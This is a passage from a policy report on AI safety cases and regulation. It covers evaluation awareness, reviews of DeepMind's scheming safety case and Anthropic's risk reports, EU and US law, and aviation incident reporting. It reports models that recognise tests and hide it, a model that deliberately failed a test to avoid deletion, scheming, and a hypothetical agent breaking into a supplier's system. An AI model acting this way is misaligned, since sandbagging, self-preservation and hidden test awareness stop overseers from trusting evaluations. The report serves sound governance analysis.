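It is even harder to show that tests are representative if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

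Considering the possibility isn't the same as acting on it, so the 96% doesn't prove that the test results were misleading. Two comparisons matter here: whether the model is more suspicious in tests than in real use, and whether suspicion changes what it does. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and d the share of real uses in which it does. Let f₁ be its failure rate when it is suspicious and f₀ its failure rate when it isn't. Then

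real failure rate − tested failure rate = (s − d) × (f₀ − f₁)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs (s) and 10% of real uses (d). It never fails when it suspects a test, but fails 2% of the time when it doesn't. It will then fail in 0.08% of test runs and 1.8% of real uses. It would have about a 79% chance of passing 300 independent trials without a failure, yet would fail about 18,000 times in a million real uses. The two failure rates would be equal if the model were as suspicious in real use as in tests, or if suspicion made no difference to its behaviour.

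Someone reviewing a safety case would need to know how much better or worse a model behaves when it suspects a test, but outsiders know little about this for current models. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic judged that in 43% of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

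Developers can't solve the problem of models recognising tests by discarding the trials in which a model says it might be in one. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI systems, expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they recognise a test.

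Inability arguments are also weaker because a model might fail a test on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. A developer can train a model further to draw out abilities it may be hiding, or build tests that look more like ordinary work. The developer then has to argue that this worked, which adds another claim to the safety case, with its own defeaters.

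### What developers have published, and what reviewers made of it

No developer appears to have published a safety case that covers all the severe risks of a frontier model. Some may have made fuller arguments in confidence, for example in the model reports they send to the EU's AI Office.

Google DeepMind has come closest in public, with a safety case for a single risk. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at the company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. They claimed that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, to do severe harm. They used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

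*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) is by six outside reviewers who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, admitting some of the argument's weak points and releasing its tests. But they found important gaps, starting with the scope. The safety case didn't define "severe harm" or explain whether its claim was about the bare model or the model with tools and memory. Its stated scope was "internal deployment", which could mean use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Chrome.

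The reviewers, who set their threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, also looked for cases that had needed no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, well short of the threshold. Both were accidents, but they show that one bad change can get past ordinary oversight. A scheming model with the right access might therefore need much less than expert stealth to cause severe harm, though only the CrowdStrike case really supports this.

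The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model had underperformed on purpose. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what would invalidate it, because it depends on the model lacking certain abilities and AI developers are actively trying to improve some of them.

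These criticisms should be tempered because the reviewers applied the standards of a real release decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document for one or had meant it as research. They also deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, as a check on the authors' confirmation bias. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field and didn't single out Google DeepMind.

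Anthropic has instead published a series of risk reports in which it argues for an overall level of risk. The first covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic asked METR, an evaluation organisation, to review it. According to METR (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and that this would also hold for later models within certain limits. METR's staff saw unredacted drafts and could ask questions, but they had to take many of the answers on trust. They also doubted that their methods would work if a developer tried to game the review.

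METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the equivalent report on Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March. This process is somewhat similar to the exchanges between British inspectors and refinery operators, except that METR can't refuse permission. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and again expected the company to revise the public text.

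METR had less access for the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a regulator should still be wary of relying on a review that the developer could have suppressed.

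### Have AI researchers copied the name and left out the method?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, published a broader critique in March 2026. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing out that nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this reasoning works only if the researchers also adopt those industries' methods, and that so far they mostly haven't.

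Feakins and colleagues mainly object that, in most of the AI literature, a developer argues that a model is safe to release only after training and testing it. Aerospace engineers test engines, for instance against bird strikes, but they consider an aircraft safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case before training and keep it up to date until they retire the model. They also want it to cover choices about training data and design that current AI safety cases tend to neglect.

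They also criticise AISI's cyberattack template for linking evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument to explain why the evidence is enough. And they ask why a hazard such as training a model towards slightly the wrong goal should count only once it might cause billions of dollars of damage.

Clymer and colleagues suggested that a decision-maker should read the safety case alongside a "risk case", a rival argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues also object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. This objection is less convincing, because the ministry rejected only Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename the safety case a "risk case". The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wrote three arguments roughly like the risk case Clymer and colleagues proposed, and recommended the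 practice to others.

Feakins and colleagues would repair AI safety cases by building them on ordinary risk management. The developer logs each hazard, eliminates it if possible, and otherwise reduces the likelihood or severity of the harm. It then records what risk remains and who has accepted it. Their example is a model that has learned about biological and chemical weapons from its training data. The data is too vast to clean completely, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals sometimes fail, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before answering. The finished safety case sets out separate controls for each hazard during development, at release and afterwards.

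AI researchers have a good reply to part of this, which is that aerospace engineers know roughly how a design change will affect risk, while AI developers usually don't. If a developer removes some documents about pathogens from the training data, it still has to test the model to find out what changed. Feakins and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research that deliberative alignment can cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That finding also comes from measuring how models behave in tests, and putting it in a better diagram doesn't make it stronger evidence. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from older industries would be hard to apply to AI, and that AI has no settled industry standards from which to derive safety requirements.

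This reply doesn't resolve the complaint about timing. A record of what the developer left out of the training data is useful partly because the model can't alter it by behaving well in a test. Developers also start using a model internally before release, so an argument prepared for the release date may come too late. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case, some of them safety engineers, similarly argued that tests of the finished product can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm without evidence of how the company built it and how the company is run.

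More record-keeping could, however, produce more of the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave complained about, especially now that AI can write the documents. Some of the same reviewers address this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They fear that a developer could have a coherent safety case that nobody making the decision understands. They propose that whoever approves a system should sign a statement of what they do and don't understand, and should be able to explain the argument, challenge it and predict what the system would do. They worked through the example of an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots. The company would have benefited from a safety case for the underlying model, but frontier developers don't currently supply them. The reviewers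 also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

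## How close do EU and US rules come to requiring a safety case?

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Under its code of practice, developers send the AI Office a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable, which is most of what a safety case is. But they can release the model without waiting for the Office to agree. California, New York and Illinois require less, and no AI safety law in force in the EU or the United States requires developers to get permission before release. None of these rules requires a document called a "safety case".

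| What the developer must do | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028. The EU code requires a framework, but often not its publication |
| Follow the framework | The same three states, with fines for breaches; the EU code |
| Report on each new model | The three states, in public; the EU code, mostly in confidence |
| Justify to an authority why the risk is acceptable | The EU code |
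| Obtain permission | Nowhere yet; the proposed MONITOR Act would require it in the United States |

These steps don't quite follow a single order, because a law can require a safety argument from the operator without requiring a decision by the regulator, or the reverse. Britain's offshore regime requires both, while the EU requires only the argument. A licensing law that approved any model with a passing score on a government test would involve a regulator's decision without asking the developer to argue that the model is safe, and the law's effectiveness would depend on the quality of the test.

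### The EU model report

The AI Act covers the subject briefly and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. It presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, although METR notes that the AI Office can exempt a model above the line or include one below it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

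Under the code, a developer must decide how much risk it will accept before it knows how a particular model performs. Its framework sets acceptance criteria for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The criteria are measurable tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. The developer compares each model with the criteria and may go ahead only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back.

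The model report records this work for one model. It covers the model's architecture, capabilities and intended behaviour, the developer's risk analysis, the safeguards, and the role of any independent evaluators. In the most important section, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed.

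Heron, the hypothetical office agent, broke into a supplier's system over a weekend. Its developer's framework might rule out any model that can break into another organisation's systems unaided. To leave a margin, the developer might treat a model as having reached that tier once it gets past the second stage of an attack. Heron never got past the first stage in trials, so the developer concludes that the risk is acceptable. It must then list what would change that conclusion. A careful developer would include customers running Heron for much longer than the two hours it had in the trials. The weekend break-in would then have been a known weak point that somebody should have been watching. Google DeepMind's scheming case lacked a list of this kind.

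The developer should also bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days.

The developer should give the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the EU market. The full report can come up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The developer must update the report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models.

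Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Office can now demand documents. If those aren't enough, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The European Commission, of which the Office is part, can then require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

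The Office could use these powers to run something close to a safety case regime, but it doesn't have to. It has no duty to respond to a model report, and its silence doesn't count as acceptance. An offshore operator in Britain needs HSE to accept its safety case, whereas Heron could be on sale for months before an official read its report. The British operator also negotiates with HSE after its first submission, while Heron's developer would negotiate with the Office only if the Office started the discussion.

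The developer also sets its own acceptance criteria. It has to justify them, but the code sets no limit like HSE's maximum of a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year. If the regulator is too busy to scrutinise the report, outsiders can't easily do so instead, because the developer has to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

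Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test for those capabilities, apply safeguards, and decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover how they use outside evaluators and secure the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

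The law makes a developer's own commitments binding, but it doesn't set the thresholds or require the safeguards to be good enough. As METR explains, a developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague and promise little, so that the company is less likely to breach it. Publishing the framework creates the opposite incentive, because journalists and rival companies can see who has promised less.

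Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Heron's developer could comply by accurately reporting that Heron had never got past the first stage of an attack in its trials. It would not have to explain why two-hour trials were long enough or list the conditions that would undermine the result.

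SB 53 has one advantage for models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. A rule that starts to apply when a model is placed on the market can miss such models or reach them late.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is very similar, but it requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban.

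Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027, bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the developer only has to supply information and pay a fee, not show that its model is safe. Operating without a statement can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest "large" developer.

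The yearly audit, which starts in 2028, is the more important addition. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor who is competent in frontier model safety, has no financial interest in the company, and is paid a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, though it can insist on confidentiality or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting duties, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

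METR points out that the Illinois audit checks procedure, and that the law doesn't direct the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. Suppose Heron's developer had promised in its framework to run trials lasting a full working day, but its staff stopped after two hours to save money. An auditor ought to catch that, but would give Heron a clean audit for the same trials if the framework had promised only two hours.

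Haddon-Cave made the same complaint about the auditors of military safety cases. Still, it is hard for outsiders to see when a company has broken a promise, and an auditor can check for this without first settling the scientific questions that make AI safety cases difficult. The Illinois audit is worth having as long as nobody takes it as a finding that a model is safe.

### The bill California vetoed

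In 2024 California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model or using it beyond testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm would have been illegal.

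SB 1047 didn't require permission either. A developer would have judged its own model and released it, and the state's attorney general could have sued if the judgement was bad, in some circumstances before any harm had occurred. But the court would have asked whether the risk was unreasonable, so the developer would have needed an argument that it wasn't. Under SB 53, the court mostly asks whether the developer published the right documents and kept its commitments.

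Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. These objections are reasonable, though they don't explain the law he signed a year later. SB 53 also selects models by the size of their training run, but it drops SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk.

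### The proposals in Congress

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The many proposals in Congress for frontier AI differ most in what a federal official could do about a model that looked dangerous.

Some US proposals would mainly require disclosure. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would enforce. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

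Other proposals would give the government access to each model but no veto. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give federal testers access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then share guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a law firm's analysis, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Warner has also tried to avoid the problem of counting operations by defining frontier models by their capabilities. Bill text from July, published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. That definition would include a dangerous model trained with little computing power, but someone would have to test a model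 to find out whether the bill covers it.

OpenAI proposed something similar in a June 2026 policy blueprint, under which every frontier model would go to CAISI, the federal testing centre, before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which analyses the blueprint in detail, found that CAISI couldn't block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

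Suppose CAISI had four teams and each evaluation took a team six weeks. It could finish about 35 a year. If developers submitted 50 models, they could put about 15 on sale without a completed evaluation and without breaking any rule. If the law required permission before sale, developers would have to delay those 15. A shortage like this seems likely on CAISI's present budget.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a draft that also covered other topics, including workforce training and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors have revised the FRONTIER Act since July, so its final provisions may differ from the original text.

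The July text had three tiers. Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to produce transparency and incident reports, even if it had no revenue. Bigger developers would also have to publish a framework and pay for an annual independent audit. The biggest, probably about five companies, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess them continuously. The federal rules would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

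The shutdown power, in section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day.

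This power is serious, and it is unusual in covering internal use, but it reverses the burden of proof found in a safety case regime, where a system stays off until its developer shows that it is safe. Under section 8, the government would have to show that the danger was imminent, so a model that nobody understood would stay in use. The July text also gave officials no subpoena power and no money to help them make that case. Only the verification organisations would have a duty to refer a danger to the Secretary, and they would cover only the biggest developers.

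Employees might fill some of that gap, but the July text did not protect them. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticised the lack of a whistleblower channel. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted to add requirements on containing models after an incident that summer involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

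A draft under negotiation in the Senate in September may have been closer to a safety case than any of these. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that it would make companies demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the same draft as a duty of care combined with a power to block releases, and reports that it would also override state AI laws. A general duty of care is one of Hopkins's five essentials for a safety case regime. A company would need something like a safety case if it had to demonstrate its precautions before release, but if it had to do so only in court, it could write its argument after the accident.

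Some members of Congress want AI models to be approved before release. A 2023 framework from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office proposed that an independent body license developers of models like GPT-4, provided they tested models before release and reported incidents. In 2025 Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill as barring a model from the market until it met the bill's safety criteria.

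MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, written in support of the bill, gives a narrower account of what it requires. On this reading, before releasing a model, a developer must give an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy detailed information, including the model's data, weights and architecture. The programme then makes recommendations to Congress, including a plan for permanent oversight. A developer that disclosed everything could apparently release a model that had done badly in the evaluation. If so, the bill makes release conditional only on disclosure, though it could easily be mistaken for a licensing law.

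The MONITOR Act would require approval, but whether this produced safety cases would depend on what developers had to submit and how the authority made its decisions. The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than requiring approval, banning artificial superintelligence and creating a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

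### What the administration already asks for

The Trump administration's stated policy is to rely on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary programme in which developers can give the government a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

In September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with the president, who called it "morally binding". A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They commissioned a report on AI risk but did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

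The task force has also set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring external auditors. This falls before the end of its 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which runs until about 12 February 2027. Without a statute, auditors have only the access that companies agree to give. Illinois law will at least define what auditors there must check.

The administration may nonetheless have required permission in one case. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Mills writes for a small AI news site, so the claim needs better confirmation. If it is right, the government can already hold up a model's distribution abroad. But export law was not designed for judging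 AI safety, and a company applying for a licence would have no published standard to base its case on.

### Permission or disclosure?

The best argument for requiring permission before release is that some releases can't be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a recall ordered by the European Commission would achieve very little. Even when the developer keeps control of the weights, customers soon build their work around the model, and an official who wants to withdraw it will face opposition from them as well as from the company. A developer that still needs permission also has a reason to answer the regulator's questions.

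Disclosure also depends on companies being candid about their own failures. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups argued that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. This is somewhat different from asking for safety cases, which let the developer choose how to show that its system is safe, because the groups wanted developers to have less of that choice.

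The best argument for requiring only disclosure is that regulators don't yet know how to decide whether to approve a safety case. Even Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, which covers a single risk, had large gaps. An official who had to approve or reject one would be guessing, and approval would reassure people more than it should. Without an agreed standard, an administration could also favour friendly companies, and a court would struggle to detect the favouritism.

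The analyst Dean Ball drafted a statute along these lines, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025). It combined transparency duties with a three-year national "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary state rules. Ball also wanted to reinforce the common law, under which people can sue a company for harming them. This is a real alternative to a regulator, since courts can judge a company by its published frameworks and test results. It works much less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, because the company can't pay for most of the damage and so has too little reason to prevent it.

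A rough calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose a share p of the models that developers submit would cause a catastrophe costing L, and reviewers would catch a share q of those models. Each review delays a release, at a cost of D. Permission is then worth having if

p × q × L > D

Suppose delay costs $50 million per model (D) and reviewers catch half of the dangerous models (q). If a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in losses (L), the damage threshold in SB 53, requiring permission is worthwhile only if more than one model in ten is that dangerous. If L is $1 trillion, one in 10,000 is enough. Someone who worries about the worst catastrophes can therefore favour permission while thinking them very unlikely. The quality of the reviewers also matters, because if q is close to zero, permission only causes delay. The formula leaves out safe models that reviewers wrongly block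 and any extra care that developers take because they expect a review.

Doubts about q are a reason not to make officials decide whether a model is safe enough, but a much weaker reason not to make developers write down why they think it is and what would prove them wrong. Writing this down costs little compared with training the model, and a regulator can learn from the answers before it is competent to veto them. The EU already requires these written explanations, and the three states could add them to the transparency reports under their laws without creating a licensing system.

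## What have aviation, medicine and data-breach reporting shown about copying a reporting system?

A developer's argument that a model is safe goes out of date unless somebody reports what the model does after release. Pilots and hospital staff have been reporting their own industries' failures for decades, and companies that lose customers' data have had to report it since the early 2000s. Other industries and countries have copied these reporting systems, with mixed results.

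### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They divided the design of a system into seven choices.

| Choice | Options | What the nine industries suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures; holding someone accountable | Few systems manage both |
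| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or outsiders; a regulator or another body | Different people know about different incidents, so several channels find more |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most systems don't cover both safety and rights |
| How far things went | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Compulsory reports usually cover serious harm; near-miss reports are mostly voluntary |
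| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory reports alone miss much of what an industry could learn |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals often need protection; companies seldom report anonymously |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Reports teach little unless someone investigates them |

The second choice is easy to get wrong because people rarely report problems to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public agency. If Heron caused a problem, the customer would probably complain to the company that sold it the service, which might not be Heron's developer. The complaint could then go unreported under a law that put duties only on developers.

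Wei and Heim looked only at American systems and didn't weigh the systems' costs against their benefits. Their framework is therefore more useful for listing the decisions a government has to make than for choosing what to do.

### Why learning and blame need different rules

A regulator can force companies to report a disaster because it will probably hear about one anyway. Often only the people involved know about a near miss. Someone acting purely out of self-interest will report one if

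R < d × P

where R is the penalty they face after reporting, P is the penalty if the regulator discovers that they kept quiet, and d is the chance that it does. After a plane crash d is close to 1, so the threat of punishment for silence works. If d is only 2% and P is $50,000, any penalty above $1,000 for people who come forward makes silence the better bet.

Harmless events far outnumber harmful ones. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Anyone who wants to learn from harmless events has to bring R close to zero, either by hiding who reported or by waiving the penalty. In a survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in lawsuits.

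An enforcement system can't hide the reporter's identity this way, because officials need to know who was responsible and to question them. The usual solution is to run two systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, requires airlines to report certain accidents and also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff.

### How American pilots report their mistakes

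On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to a NASA presentation. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that United had quickly warned its own crews, but nobody warned the other airlines.

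The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had agreed that NASA should receive the reports, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA suited the job because it had no power to punish anyone. It also wanted the reports for its own research on human error, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Congress later strengthened the arrangement. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, told the pilots' association AOPA that legislation names NASA as the recipient, rather than just "some third party", and that this helped to build trust.

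The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it on with the names included. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. If a report contains an urgent warning, NASA removes the names and alerts the FAA and anyone else who needs to know.

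The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts, who include retired controllers, mechanics and pilots, can use these to contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, posts it back and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, and wrote in 2021 that there had never been a breach of confidentiality under NASA.

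Suppose a pilot climbs above the assigned altitude by mistake and reports it to NASA. The FAA can't learn the pilot's name from the report, but it may find out from the radar record. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
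- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

In the inequality above, the waiver sets R to zero and lowers the penalty if the FAA finds out some other way. A pilot who isn't sure whether anyone noticed the mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate recklessness.

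By 2023 ASRS had received over two million reports, and Wei and Heim conclude that it has produced safety information unavailable elsewhere. According to NASA, one of its alerts, about an oscillating aircraft wing, helped prompt the FAA to act. These are good signs that people trust the system, but they don't show how many crashes it has prevented. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how common a mistake is, because pilots may be quicker to report mistakes they think the FAA will discover.

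### What the copies kept and changed

NASA helped found a group of 13 nations that run similar systems for aviation. Britain's Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) dates from 1982 and is now run by an independent charity. Like NASA's system, it is confidential and separate from the regulator. Its staff raise problems with the airline or the authorities if the reporter consents.

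As a charity, however, CHIRP can't promise immunity from a regulator's penalties, so it has to rely much more on confidentiality. It also has a narrower job. *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, points out that since 1976 Britain has had a separate scheme requiring reports of a wide range of safety events. The United States lacked an equivalent, so ASRS partly filled that gap. A country that copied ASRS without checking what else its own regulator collected could duplicate an existing scheme or leave a gap in its reporting.

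In another variation, pilots report to a programme run by their own airline, and the FAA gives them limited immunity (NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes the early programmes). The FAA administers these programmes with labour unions.

The American railways seem to have made the closest copy of aviation's system. Their Confidential Close Call Reporting System also sends reports to NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. A pilot can report to NASA without the airline's agreement, whereas a railway worker gets the programme's protection only if the employer has signed an agreement with the union and the Federal Railroad Administration. The designers kept NASA as the trusted recipient but let each company decide whether to join, which probably explains much of the low take-up.

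Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would work for AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, most of their staff have no union, and a close relationship with the regulator could give developers undue influence over it.

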